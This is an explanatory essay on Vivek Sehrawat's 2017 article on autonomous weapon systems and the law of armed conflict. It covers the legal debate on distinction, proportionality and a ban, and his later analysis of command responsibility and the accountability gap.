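# Vivek Sehrawat's 2017 article on autonomous weapons and the law of armed conflict

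## The legal debate on autonomous weapons before 2017

In February 2017 the legal scholar Vivek Sehrawat published "Autonomous weapon system: Law of armed conflict (LOAC) and other legal challenges" in the journal *Computer Law & Security Review*. An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is, roughly, a weapon that finds and attacks its own targets once switched on. The law of armed conflict (LOAC), which many lawyers call international humanitarian law, is the set of rules on how states and armed groups may fight. By the time the article appeared, lawyers had been arguing for more than four years over whether such weapons could ever satisfy those rules and whether states should ban them by treaty. Anyone writing on the subject in 2017 inherited the terms and main positions of that debate.

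### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Anderson and Waxman (2017), in *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law*, date the public debate to November 2012. That month, the US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomy in weapons, setting policy for a military that expected to automate more of its equipment. The same month, the advocacy organisation Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic called for a pre-emptive ban in their report *Losing Humanity*.

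The 2012 directive's definition became the usual starting point for the debate before 2017, and *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) quotes it. Under this definition, a weapon system is autonomous if, "once activated," it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". To engage a target is to attack it. The definition includes systems that a person watches and can override, as long as the system can select and attack targets without that person. The Department issued a new directive on 25 January 2023. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* accepted that the Department was serious about having policies for these weapons but judged the new directive an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks.

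*Losing Humanity* classified weapons by their degree of human involvement. With a human in the loop, the weapon uses force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it selects and attacks targets under the supervision of an operator who can override it. With a human out of the loop, it selects and attacks targets without human input. Human Rights Watch also considered a weapon with a nominal supervisor "fully autonomous" if the supervision was too limited to make a difference. A weapon whose operator has two seconds to veto a launch would plausibly qualify.

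These categories are less firm than they look. Anderson and Waxman describe a continuum along which the same machine can move depending on its settings, its operator's training and the speed of the fight. *Autonomous Weapons and IHL*, an article in *International Law Studies*, more bluntly calls the distinction between in, on and out of the loop relative and "not very helpful".

Because the definitions were vague, the two sides could not agree on whether the weapons existed. Schmitt and Thurnher, who both taught law at the US Naval War College, treated missile defences such as Patriot and Aegis as human-supervised systems and wrote that no fully autonomous weapon had gone beyond the design stage. Two years later, in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, Crootof (2015) replied that several states already had them. One example was the Israeli Harpy, which loiters in the air until it detects a radar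 that fits its programmed parameters and then destroys it. Whoever launches the Harpy does not know which radar it will hit, and the definitions do not make clear whether choosing the class "enemy radars" counts as a human selecting the target.

### An unlawful weapon and an unlawful use

Schmitt and Thurnher argued that much of the early debate went wrong because critics confused two questions. The first is whether a weapon is unlawful in itself, so that no one may use it against anyone. Biological weapons are the standard example. The second is whether a particular use of a lawful weapon breaks the rules, as when a soldier shoots a prisoner with an ordinary rifle.

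The legal standard for finding a weapon unlawful in itself is high. Anderson and Waxman list three grounds: the weapon is indiscriminate by nature, it causes combatants unnecessary suffering, or its harmful effects cannot be controlled. Autonomy is not among them, and a weapon that is bad at telling targets apart is not necessarily indiscriminate by nature. Schmitt and Thurnher give the example of the inaccurate SCUD missiles that Iraq fired in the 1990–91 Gulf War. Firing them towards cities was plainly unlawful, but Iraq could lawfully have fired them at troops in open desert. By the same reasoning, an AWS that cannot tell a civilian from a soldier could lawfully attack a tank formation in a remote desert, or warships far from any shipping lane, provided that its operators can confine it to that area. Schmitt and Thurnher accept that an anti-personnel AWS built for use in cities would be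 unlawful in itself if it could not make that distinction.

This seems right as a reading of the existing law, but it shows only that a general ban would be new law, not that new law would be a bad idea. The ban's supporters wanted new law, as the title of *The Need for New Law to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, makes plain. Crootof reports their answer to the desert cases, that narrow hypotheticals should not stand in the way of a ban, and objects that this is a policy response to a legal argument. That is true, but a proposal for a treaty is a matter of policy. The real problem with the supporters' case was their stronger claim that fully autonomous weapons could never obey the rules on how to conduct an attack.

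### Distinction

The rule of distinction requires fighters to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Its main treaty text is Article 48 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but Schmitt and Thurnher accept that the rule binds every state as customary law.

To identify a lawful target, a machine must first detect something from its heat, movement, shape or radio emissions, then recognise what it is, such as a tank or a person with a rifle, and finally judge its legal status. Wagner (2012), in *Autonomy in the Battlespace*, describes recognition as matching measured features against a stored profile, and expected machines to do it accurately for some kinds of target in the near future. A profile may be of little use for judging legal status. A man with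 a rifle may be a soldier, a hunter or a farmer guarding his house. A person's legal status can also change while their body, clothes and weapon stay the same. Civilians lose protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. Soldiers gain protection when they clearly express an intention to surrender or are incapacitated by wounds, provided that they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape.

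Wagner adapted an example from the robotics literature. Soldiers acting on a false tip are about to enter a family compound in a village where people carry the kirpan, a ceremonial Sikh dagger. Some boys with daggers run towards the gate after a ball. Their father runs after them, shouting in a language the soldiers do not know. A machine might detect every person and recognise every blade correctly and still classify the scene as an attack. Wagner thought that recognising fear in a father's face, or that a running child is playing, was far beyond the robotics of the time. Human Rights Watch (2016) made the same point more generally that December, arguing that better sensors would not be enough because distinction also depends on gauging human intention.

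Schmitt and Thurnher answered that the law has never required such insight from weapons with human operators. Pilots fire at aircraft far beyond visual range, where they cannot read anyone's intentions from a face. People also make terrible mistakes, sometimes at close quarters. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, believing it was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. In 1994 American F-15 pilots made a close visual pass of two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down.

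These cases seriously weaken the idea that a human in the loop guarantees good targeting, but they do much less to answer Wagner's example. Both disasters involved mistakes about an aircraft's identity or flight path, which instruments can measure well. The kirpan case requires judging what people are doing and why, and Schmitt and Thurnher themselves conceded in 2013 that software for recognising intent was in its infancy.

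Schmitt and Thurnher proposed a way of handling uncertainty. LOAC requires an attacker who is in doubt to treat a person as a civilian, but only when the doubt would make a reasonable attacker hesitate. In theory, a machine could assign values to its sensor data and hold its fire whenever the remaining doubt exceeded a preset limit. A child's height would lower the probability that the target is a combatant, and the firing of a weapon would raise it. Someone would still have to choose the limit, and they would allow a higher one on an active battlefield than in a quiet district.

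Crootof noticed a weakness in the argument that autonomous weapons could be used lawfully in places without civilians, such as empty deserts. Using them there removes the risk to civilians, but there may still be wounded fighters, whom it is unlawful to attack. This is a better argument against autonomous weapons than the usual one about civilians, but it applies only to weapons that target people, not to those such as shipboard guns that shoot down incoming missiles.

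### Proportionality

An attack on a lawful target may still be unlawful because of the harm it would do to civilians nearby. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The test is what the attacker expected at the time, not how many people eventually died.

This hypothetical case elaborates one in Schmitt and Thurnher. An enemy command post stands beside some houses, and an attack on it would probably kill five civilians. In the first week of the war, the post is directing an offensive, and destroying it might halt the advance. Months later, the enemy army is in disarray and the post commands almost nobody. The expected harm is still five deaths, and a sensor trained on the building would detect no difference. Yet the attack might be lawful in the first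 week and unlawful months later, because destroying the post would then bring less military advantage.

Machines could handle part of this calculation. American forces already used a procedure that estimated collateral damage based on the weapon's precision and blast, the structure of nearby buildings and the likelihood that people are inside them. Schmitt and Thurnher saw no obstacle to programming something similar. But the procedure only estimates harm, and a commander must still decide how valuable the target is.

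Wagner doubted that anyone could program the rest. An AWS would have to put a value on the military advantage, decide how much civilian loss is acceptable and weigh one against the other, but states have never agreed on a formula for this. He cited a general who watched two hours of video of a compound, saw insurgents come and go with weapons, and ordered its destruction although civilians were inside. The general reasoned that the insurgents' presence should have warned the civilians. Wagner found this debatable at the very least, and asked whether programmers should encode the general's analysis or someone else's.

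Schmitt and Thurnher proposed that humans do the weighing beforehand. A commander might fix the greatest civilian loss acceptable for a given type of target, say one civilian for one enemy tank in a high-intensity war, and the machine would attack only within that limit. They argued that the figure need not be exact, because the law requires commanders to act reasonably and in good faith, and machines should not be held to a higher standard than people. They agreed with Wagner that machines were unlikely to make robust assessments of military advantage on their own soon. The disagreement was therefore narrower than the rhetoric on either side suggested, and concerned whether a human judgment made before launch is good enough.

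### Judgment before launch on a changing battlefield

Anderson and Waxman also rely on the idea that a commander who sends out an AWS must consider the likely presence of civilians, the expected advantage and the weapon's limitations, so compliance depends on human judgment as well as on the software.

Suppose that in the morning the commander in the hypothetical case sets a limit of five civilian deaths and launches a weapon that will search for command posts all day. At noon the enemy's army collapses. In the evening the weapon finds a post, estimates that an attack would kill five civilians, and attacks because that is within its limit. The weapon has followed its instructions, but the harm is now excessive relative to the military advantage. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive,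 which a pilot who had heard about the collapse could do.

Schmitt and Thurnher wrote that the longer the time since the last human programming, the greater the risk of results the commander did not anticipate, and the less reasonable the decision to use the weapon becomes. They suggested, among other remedies, updating the limits by radio during the mission. That would help in the evening attack if the link held. But part of their military case for autonomy was that enemies can jam or sever such links, and they acknowledged that underwater systems may be out of reach once launched. Radio updates therefore cannot be relied on to keep a weapon lawful when it is used for its ability to work without contact.

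Stricter settings are a more promising remedy. Anderson and Waxman suggest programming an AWS to hold its fire if it detects any civilian, a standard well above what the law requires. If no civilians or civilian property are at risk, there is no harm to weigh against the target's value, so a change in that value no longer matters for proportionality. The approach then depends on distinction, since the machine has to detect the civilians.

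Judgment before launch thus looks adequate for a brief engagement in a confined space, such as a warship's defence against incoming missiles, where little can change between activation and attack. It seems poorly suited to a weapon that roams among people for hours. The 2012 directive partly reflects this by requiring that an AWS complete its engagements within a time consistent with the commander's intentions, or else stop or seek further human input.

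### The dispute over a ban

The campaign for a treaty moved fast. According to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of civil society groups, began work in April 2013. The next month Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial killing, called for national moratoria. That November, 117 states parties to the Convention on Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of arms, agreed to hold a meeting of experts. Crootof writes that representatives of more than eighty states attended it in May 2014, and a further meeting followed in April 2015.

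Ban supporters predicted that machines would not be able to comply with the rules of distinction and proportionality. They also argued that a machine should never decide to kill a person, and asked who would be held responsible for unlawful harm. But much of their legal case depended on the prediction, and Anderson and Waxman, who had opposed a ban since 2013, attacked it. In their 2017 chapter, they accept that fully autonomous weapons may never meet the required standards, but they argue that nobody had grounds for saying what research into machine decision-making could not achieve, since it was only a few decades old. Their continuum also poses a practical problem for a treaty, because a ban needs a line between the automated and the autonomous, and they expect that line to keep moving.

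Schmitt and Thurnher called a ban premature and warned that it could lead to more civilian deaths. When several feasible means would achieve the same military advantage, LOAC requires an attacker to choose the one likely to harm civilians least. If an AWS were more precise than a piloted aircraft, that duty would favour it. Under a ban, the attacker could lawfully use the aircraft and kill more people. The argument is valid, but it depends on a machine that nobody had built, so it is as much a prediction as Human Rights Watch's.

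Crootof thought a ban was unlikely to succeed because states already owned useful autonomous weapons, used them lawfully, and were unlikely to give them up. Other opponents, writing within two years of Crootof, had called a ban too early because the weapons did not yet exist. Of eight conditions that seem to help a weapons ban succeed, Crootof found only the engagement of civil society clearly present, and recommended international regulation instead.

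The two sides agreed more about what the law allowed at the time than their conclusions suggest. Wagner accepted that an AWS might lawfully attack a remote target where civilians were almost certainly absent. He thought such cases were too rare for the weapons to be useful, whereas Schmitt and Thurnher expected such cases to matter a good deal in war at sea or in the desert. Neither side supported its estimate with a count of the missions that modern forces fly or sail. In December 2016 Human Rights Watch was still arguing that it was unwise to proceed on the assumption that these weapons might one day comply with the law.

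## The 2017 article: what is known of its claims and how it has been cited

Sehrawat's 2017 article appears on pages 38 to 56 of *Computer Law & Security Review*, volume 33, issue 1. This section is based on other works, chiefly Sehrawat's own later writing, and not on the article's text. Those works report a few of its claims about how AWS come into use and about criminal responsibility. They do not show how Sehrawat defined an AWS in 2017, or whether he thought one could comply with the rules of distinction and proportionality.

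### Sehrawat's research on drones

Sehrawat comes from the suburbs of Delhi. He earned degrees in commerce and law in India and a master's in law at the University of California, Davis, then went to the University of Kansas for an SJD, the research doctorate of American law schools. According to *Drones and Security* (2019), a story in KU Law's magazine, he received the doctorate in December 2017, ten months after the article appeared. His dissertation, "Drones: The Role of LOAC, Targeted Killing, International Law, and Privacy Law", covered the military use of drones, with examples from Pakistan, Afghanistan, Syria and Yemen, and compared privacy rules in the United States, the United Kingdom and India.

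The article therefore came out while Sehrawat was still a doctoral student, on a subject close to that of the dissertation. It is less certain that the article was part of the doctoral project, since the magazine story does not name it. An author's note in Sehrawat's *Autonomous Weapon System and Command Responsibility* (2021), published in the *Florida Journal of International Law*, says that he "continued" his work on drones and the legal implications of AWS at Davis after the doctorate. That wording suggests he had begun work on both in Kansas, which fits the dates.

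Most of his other publications on weapons concern drones. In 2017 he also published *Legal Status of Drones Under LOAC and International Law* in a Penn State law journal, and in 2018 he published an article on liability for domestic drones. Mahindra University, where he has taught law since December 2021, lists these on its page *Vivek Sehrawat* alongside the 2017 and Florida articles on AWS.

### The claims that Sehrawat later cited

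In the Florida article, Sehrawat cites the 2017 article in seven of 196 footnotes: notes 1 to 6 and note 13. All seven fall within the first two pages of the introduction. None gives a page number, although he gives one for many of his other sources, so a reader cannot tell which part of a nineteen-page article is supposed to support each claim. (Note 1 dates the article to 2016, but the volume and opening page are the same.)

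The claim attached to note 1 is that the legality of AWS is an important issue as technology advances and machines become able to operate without human control. This is a reason to study the subject, but it does not commit Sehrawat to any view on whether the weapons are lawful.

Notes 4 and 5 support an account in which armed forces adopt AWS gradually, as sensors and the analysis of sensor data improve, and because military operations are getting faster. Speed matters most where a person cannot keep up, as when a ship's crew has seconds to stop an incoming missile. Sehrawat adds another reason, political pressure to protect combatants, civilians and property. Pressure to protect civilians may well lead a government to buy a weapon, but it is not evidence that the weapon will protect them. That depends on whether the machine can tell civilians from soldiers, which Wagner disputed with Schmitt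 and Thurnher.

Sehrawat's most definite claim, at note 6, is a forecast that automation will be a general feature of battlefields, while "genuine autonomy in weapons will probably remain rare for the foreseeable future".

How bold this forecast was depends on the meaning of "genuine". Crootof had pointed out that several states already had autonomous weapons under the broad definition in the 2012 American directive. The British definition, which Sehrawat quotes elsewhere in the Florida article, is much stricter and requires an autonomous system to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". A missile battery clearly cannot do this, so the forecast was safe under the British definition.

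Sehrawat does not say in the Florida article which sense the forecast uses, and his own usage there is looser than the British definition. He calls Iron Dome, Israel's rocket defence, autonomous because it can identify, track and engage targets without human interference, and reports that it has shot down more than 1,700 rockets and mortar shells. If Iron Dome is autonomous, "rare" can describe only how many such systems exist, since a rare type of weapon can still be used constantly.

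### Who answers for a war crime

In the remaining citations, in notes 2 and 3, Sehrawat cites the 2017 article for the rule that individuals are criminally responsible for war crimes they commit, attempt, assist, plan or instigate. This is ordinary international criminal law, and it applies whatever weapon is used.

In the next sentence of the Florida article, Sehrawat turns to machines and writes that it is unclear who would be accountable when an AWS kills people or commits a war crime. That sentence has no footnote. Sehrawat may well have said the same in 2017, but the citation does not establish this, so the claim can be attributed only to the Florida article until someone finds it in an earlier source.

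Sehrawat reports that Human Rights Watch considers three groups who might answer for an AWS's crimes: commanders, programmers and manufacturers. In note 13, he cites the 2017 article for the point that prosecuting any of them successfully is hard, because the prosecutor must prove "the intention or knowledge of AWS". Read literally, the phrase could mean the machine's own intention, but it almost certainly refers to the people being prosecuted. The sentence is about prosecuting people, and Sehrawat says later in the citing article that commanders and programmers may lack the knowledge or intent that such crimes require.

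Suppose an AWS destroys a bus full of civilians after classifying it as a troop carrier. The commander had used the same weapon many times without trouble, the programmer's code had passed its tests, and the manufacturer had delivered what the army ordered. A court trying any of them for deliberately attacking civilians would need evidence of what that person knew or intended, which the destruction of the bus would not provide.

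Note 13 does not separate two different problems. A commander may have known that the weapon confused buses with troop carriers, but the prosecutor cannot prove it. Better records of testing and briefings would help with that. Or nobody may have known, in which case there is no guilty mind to prove. Only the second problem is what philosophers and lawyers call a responsibility gap, a case in which a machine causes unlawful harm and no human can fairly be held responsible. The wording attached to note 13 concerns what a prosecutor must prove, so it supports the claim that convictions would be difficult. It does not show that Sehrawat argued in 2017 that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap.

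### What the citations leave out

In the Florida article, just after a run of citations to the 2017 article, Sehrawat writes that prohibitory treaties are unworkable and ethically questionable. The source given in notes 7 and 8 is a 2012 paper by Anderson and Waxman, whose opposition to a ban was well known, so the statement is not evidence that the 2017 article took a position on a treaty ban.

Sehrawat relies on other people's work for the questions that had dominated the debate before 2017. The Florida article cites *Losing Humanity* for the division of weapons into those with a human in, on or out of the loop. It cites Christof Heyns's contribution to a 2014 Red Cross expert meeting for the view, which Sehrawat attributes to "some scholars", that AWS cannot meet the requirements of distinction and proportionality. Sehrawat also assumes, for the purposes of the Florida article, that AWS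 are not illegal weapons and that armed forces may use them in some circumstances. Sehrawat does not cite an earlier article on AWS and LOAC at that point, although a reference to one would have been natural.

In the Florida article, Sehrawat complains that no scholar has created a coherent definition of autonomy in weapons "from a command responsibility perspective". Command responsibility usually means a commander's criminal liability for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes. Taken literally, the complaint covers his own earlier work, but the 2017 article may still have defined an AWS in some other way, for instance by borrowing the American directive's wording.

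### Drones as a comparison

Sehrawat's view of drones is easier to establish. He added a chapter to his dissertation and published it as a book, *Drones and the Law* (2021), whose title page misspells his name as "Seharwat". According to the book's introduction, the second chapter argues that drones should be treated like any other weapon and that they offer "extensive and enhanced opportunities for compliance with LOAC". The chapter discusses whether drones are lawful weapons separately from whether they are used lawfully, a distinction Schmitt and Thurnher had urged critics of AWS to make.

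The introduction describes drone strikes as "spectacularly successful" at finding and killing targeted enemies. Sehrawat was more guarded when speaking to the Kansas magazine. KU Law reported that he had come to think of drones as a great technology while doing the research, but he added, "It depends how you handle it."

None of this can replace the missing argument about AWS, because the book treats a drone, for everyday purposes, as an aircraft controlled by a pilot on the ground. A person therefore still decides whether someone on the screen is a fighter or a civilian, and whether the target is worth the likely harm to civilians nearby. In the Florida article, Sehrawat distinguishes AWS from remote-controlled drones such as the Predator and Reaper because an onboard computer chooses the targets in an AWS.

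The distinction between drones and AWS is not entirely clear because, according to the book, people also use "drone" for aircraft capable of autonomous flight. But an aircraft that can fly itself may still be unable to decide whom to attack. Someone could consistently hold that drones improve compliance with LOAC because their crews can watch and wait, and that AWS would worsen it because they have no crew. Someone else could favour both. The book does not show which view Sehrawat took of AWS in 2017.

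### Citations by other scholars

A short search found no independent work that discusses or lists the 2017 article. The only citation it found is in Sehrawat's own Florida article, where he cites the 2017 article for introductory points without discussing its argument or saying whether he has changed his mind about any of it. The search was too brief to show that other scholars have neglected the article or to support a citation count.

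Sehrawat's article does not appear in the LAWS & War Crimes Project's *Bibliography* (2019), which a research team at the Graduate Institute in Geneva compiled for people studying lethal autonomous weapons. The bibliography's section on regulation has 55 entries, including six journal articles from 2017, and its section on responsibility has another 15.

The article's absence from the LAWS & War Crimes Project's list is very weak evidence that the field ignored it. The project describes the list as introductory and doesn't claim that it is complete. The list also omits Wagner's *Autonomy in the Battlespace* and Human Rights Watch's 2015 report on accountability for these weapons, *Mind the Gap*, although the field has clearly not ignored Human Rights Watch. It contains nothing from *Computer Law & Security Review*, so the compilers may not have looked in a journal better known for computer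 law than for the law of war.

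## Sehrawat's later article on command responsibility

In the Florida article, Sehrawat asks whom a court could punish when an AWS does something that would be a war crime if a soldier had done it. He assumes that armed forces may lawfully use AWS in some circumstances, so he can leave aside most of what divided Wagner from Schmitt and Thurnher. He starts with a case in which a lawful weapon with no human in the loop has carried out an attack that went wrong.

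He looks for the answer in command responsibility, and begins its history with Sun Tzu. A 1439 ordinance of Charles VII of France already contained the main idea. It held a captain responsible for his company's abuses, and for any offender who escaped punishment through the captain's negligence. Both the ordinance and the modern doctrine assume that the offender is a person.

### Ordering a crime and failing to prevent one

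Sehrawat uses "command responsibility" more broadly than usual. He applies it both to commanders who order a crime, which he calls direct responsibility, and to commanders who fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, which he calls indirect. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) uses the term only for the failure to act. A prosecutor has to prove different things in the two cases, so it matters which one a legal text covers.

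Sehrawat conflates ordering crimes with failing to prevent them when he discusses the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court. Under the label of command responsibility, he quotes Article 25(3)(b), which covers anyone who "orders, solicits or induces" a crime. The Statute's provision on commanders who fail to act is Article 28, which Miller cites for the doctrine in *Command Responsibility* and Sehrawat never mentions. The error may have come from the source in his footnote, a Red Cross collection of state practice on Rule 152 of customary law, which concerns orders. Immediately afterwards, he correctly quotes Rule 153, which concerns the failure to prevent crimes.

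The omission matters because the two texts set different standards of knowledge. Rule 153 requires that commanders knew or "had reason to know" of the crimes, while Article 28 requires only that a military commander should have known. Human Rights Watch, applying the "reason to know" standard, writes that commanders are not liable for negligently failing to find things out unless some alarming information has already reached them. Miller, a US Army lawyer, holds that they must seek out information that is reasonably available. An officer who launches a new weapon without asking for its test results might therefore be liable under Article 28 but not under Rule 153. This would have made Article 28 more useful to Sehrawat than the article he quoted.

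Sehrawat thinks "ordering" is the commander's act that best fits an AWS. He says the prosecutor must show that the commander was aware of a substantial likelihood that carrying out the order would lead to a crime. He also says the order must go to a subordinate. A colonel who launches the weapon personally, rather than telling a lieutenant to do it, has therefore not given such an order, unless a court is willing to treat a machine's settings as orders.

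### The three-part test applied to a machine

Sehrawat writes that a commander is indirectly responsible if they had effective control over a subordinate, knew or had reason to know of the subordinate's crime, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent, punish or report it.

On control, he asks who the subordinate would be. If it is the machine, someone would have to punish it, which he says is impossible. If it is the programmer, a court could punish the commander, but programmers are seldom a commander's subordinates in the legal sense. Human Rights Watch describes effective control as the material ability to prevent or punish crimes. A battalion commander, for example, has no such power over a contractor's engineer who finished the code three years before the war.

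Treating the machine as the subordinate raises a more basic problem than punishment. Human Rights Watch points out that a commander can be liable only if a subordinate has committed a crime, which requires a guilty mind as well as a forbidden act. A machine that kills a surrendering soldier has no such mind, so there is no crime that the commander failed to prevent. Sehrawat later writes that an AWS lacks intentionality and that the doctrine concerns crimes by persons, not machines. Yet he leaves this point out of his test, where it would have ended the inquiry at the first element. His discussion of knowledge and preventive measures therefore matters only if the law changes, and he does mention that a commander's duty of supervision might be extended to AWS by analogy.

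If states made that change, prosecutors would still have to prove knowledge. Sehrawat says this would be hard, but adds only that the maker of a chip or program that fails may struggle to find the fault. That could make an attack hard to explain afterwards, but the test depends on what the commander knew beforehand.

Human Rights Watch asks better questions. If a drone in the north of a country fires on an ambulance, and a commander in the south who uses the same model reads the report, is that commander now on notice about every drone of that model, or only about the one that fired? Does a mistake about distinction also give warning of mistakes about proportionality? Human Rights Watch counts this uncertainty as an obstacle to accountability, but notice about other drones seems easier to establish than notice about other soldiers. Two drones running the same software probably share the same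 fault, so one drone's mistake is better evidence about the next drone than one private's crime is about the next private.

Responsibility is hardest to assign for the first ambulance a weapon hits. A court can try a soldier for a crime that no superior could have foreseen, but if a machine strikes unlawfully before it has any known failures, there is no perpetrator to try and no commander who was on notice. Human Rights Watch argues that a weapon could strike unlawfully several times before anyone had a duty to stop it.

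Sehrawat writes that the reasonable and necessary preventive measure is to ban AWS or punish their developer. No commander in the field can do either, but Rule 153 requires only the measures in a commander's power. A commander can ground the model, confine it to a smaller area, shorten its missions or report the fault. Sehrawat himself says elsewhere in the article that a commander who learns that a faulty AWS has killed civilians, and fails to investigate, could be liable. Human Rights Watch objects that an AWS may act too fast for anyone to stop it, or may lose its radio link. This is a good defence for a commander accused of failing to halt an attack already under way, but not for one who knew about the fault and launched the weapon anyway.

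### The cancelled arrest in Nablus

Sehrawat's main example is an Israeli battalion commander who had orders to detain three suspected terrorists in Nablus but cancelled the mission. As he approached the city, his intelligence officer told him that spotters had found the suspects surrounded by school-age children. The commander saw three options: cancel the mission, go ahead whatever happened to the children, or play "cat and mouse" with the suspects.

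According to the Florida article, he reasoned that "the costs of collateral damage did not outweigh the benefits" of the arrests, and that he could complete the mission later. As printed, the quoted clause is a reason to go ahead. It would support his decision only if it said that the benefits of the arrests did not outweigh the likely harm to the children. His remark about completing the mission later fits that reading, because being able to make the arrests later reduces the benefit of making them immediately. Sehrawat credits the story to Guiora's *Accountability and Decision Making in Autonomous Warfare* (2017), and it is unclear from his text whether the slip is his own or Guiora's.

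Sehrawat says that the example highlights both responsibility and the importance of human input. But it shows little about responsibility, because the commander called off the mission. There was no unlawful harm for anyone to answer for, so none of the three elements of the test applies.

The case for human input is better but needs some care. A machine might manage part of what the commander did, since a programmer could tell it to abort whenever it detects a child, much as Anderson and Waxman suggested for civilians in general. Deciding that the arrests could wait would be harder to program, because it depends on what else the army knew and planned. The commander might also have refused the raid even if the law allowed it. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, argue against AWS even if they follow the rules on conducting hostilities better than people do. The Nablus commander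 is a better example for that kind of argument than for Sehrawat's, because his restraint would be valuable even if no rule demanded it.

### Programmers, manufacturers and states

If the commander is not liable, the programmer may still be. Sehrawat says that someone who deliberately programs an AWS to commit war crimes could be liable even if they wrote the code in peacetime, as long as the weapon carries out the crimes during an armed conflict. He extends this to a programmer who knowingly releases a weapon that cannot comply with distinction. These are the easy cases because the programmer acted knowingly.

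Sehrawat also quotes Armin Krishnan, who has written a book on military robots, on how to divide blame. Krishnan holds the manufacturer at fault if the robot operates outside its specified parameters, and the commander at fault if someone uses it in circumstances that make its use illegal. This leaves out a weapon that stays within its specifications, in a place where its use is lawful, and still mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, perhaps because the people who wrote the specifications did not anticipate that kind of bus. Sehrawat does not notice the missing case, although critics of AWS worry about it most.

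He suggests that civil lawsuits could give manufacturers a reason to make safer weapons, and compares them to consumer suits over defective goods. He draws the comparison from the United States, where it is weak. According to Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap*, American contractors are generally immune if the government approved precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor did not hide a known danger. Courts also bar claims that arise from combat. After the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, the passengers' heirs could sue neither the United States nor the maker of the ship's air-defence weapon. Even without immunity, a civilian's death would not prove a defect, because LOAC allows some incidental deaths and the weapon may have worked as designed. Sehrawat cites *Mind the Gap* repeatedly but does not discuss these immunities.

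States are easier to hold responsible, at least in theory. Sehrawat borrows two conditions from the *Tallinn Manual*, a work on international law and cyber warfare: the act must be attributable to the state, and it must breach one of the state's international obligations. He applies them to an AWS that malfunctions abroad and kills innocent civilians, and concludes that the state using it would be responsible. Attribution is simple when a state's own forces launch the weapon. But he concludes too quickly that there is a breach, because civilian deaths do not by themselves violate LOAC. A court would still have to ask what the attackers expected and what precautions they took. His other argument, that a state is responsible if it deploys an AWS without adequate testing and review, is stronger because it identifies something the state did wrong.

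A state responsible for violating the law of armed conflict may have to stop the conduct and pay compensation, though Sehrawat notes that this seldom happens. Human Rights Watch accepts that assigning responsibility to the state would be relatively easy, but still sees a gap because no individual would face punishment. State responsibility can compensate victims, but it does not address that objection.

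### Whether a prosecutor must prove intent

Sehrawat relies on the philosopher Robert Sparrow's classic 2007 statement of the responsibility gap. In the passage that Danaher (2017) quotes in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, Sparrow says that a machine cannot be punished, and that insisting on blaming the officer who sent it means sometimes blaming that officer for actions beyond the officer's control. Human Rights Watch used this concern as a legal argument for a ban.

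Michael Schmitt thought talk of this kind had "muddled" the debate. In a passage Sehrawat reproduces, Schmitt says that any commander who launches an AWS into a particular environment is accountable for that decision under international criminal law, as with any other weapon. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on autonomous weapons, likewise suggests that the person who activated the weapon may be a better candidate for blame than the tool, though it concedes that this can seem unfair when the machine acts unpredictably. Schmitt is right that there is always a decision to examine, but a commander who made it carefully and on good evidence has committed no crime by making it, so Sparrow's problem remains in such cases.

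In *Accountability and Autonomous Weapons*, Dunlap (2016) gives the more specific reply, arguing that nobody can guarantee accountability but that the existing legal tools are sufficient. As Sehrawat reports it, Dunlap bases this argument on negligence. In *United States v. Kick*, the US Court of Military Appeals explained that the armed forces need to treat a killing through simple negligence as a crime because their members handle weapons, explosives and aircraft every day, and carelessness with them is exceptionally dangerous. Article 119 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the US armed forces, also makes it manslaughter to kill someone through "culpable negligence" without intending to kill or seriously injure. An officer who sent an AWS into a crowded town after ignoring reports that it misidentified buses could face such a charge.

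This is an omission in *Mind the Gap*, which discusses negligence mainly as a basis for civil claims. Sehrawat accepts the reply and writes that Human Rights Watch is wrong to think that criminal liability requires intent. But a few pages earlier he writes that a commander is criminally liable only if the prosecutor proves that the commander intended a crime, and he does not reconcile the two statements.

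Part of the conflict disappears if they refer to different bodies of law. A US court-martial can convict an officer of negligent homicide without finding that a war crime took place, whereas the war crime of attacking civilians requires intent. But Sehrawat does not limit his statement in this way, and it would still be too broad as a statement of international law. His test for command responsibility is met if the commander had reason to know of the crimes, and his standard for ordering a crime is awareness of a substantial likelihood that it will be committed. He also quotes the Red Cross's view that acting wilfully includes recklessness, meaning that a person accepts the possibility of a result without being certain of it. If intent were always necessary, command responsibility would almost never apply.

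Dunlap's reply also has limits. American military law does not bind another country's officers, and a conviction for negligent homicide does not carry the particular condemnation of a war crime conviction. More importantly, negligence requires a risk that the defendant should have foreseen, so it closes the gap for commanders only if they were careless.

### Accidents without a culprit

Scholars disagree about whether harm for which no one is criminally liable reveals a gap in responsibility or is just an accident. Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, expects that autonomous weapons will eventually sink a cruise ship or bring down a passenger jet without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly, and holds that no one can or should be criminally liable in such cases. Heller (2023) defends the weapons more strongly. He argues that soldiers already kill civilians through honest mistakes that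 are not crimes, so the gap should worry people only if autonomous weapons widen it. He expects the weapons to make fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

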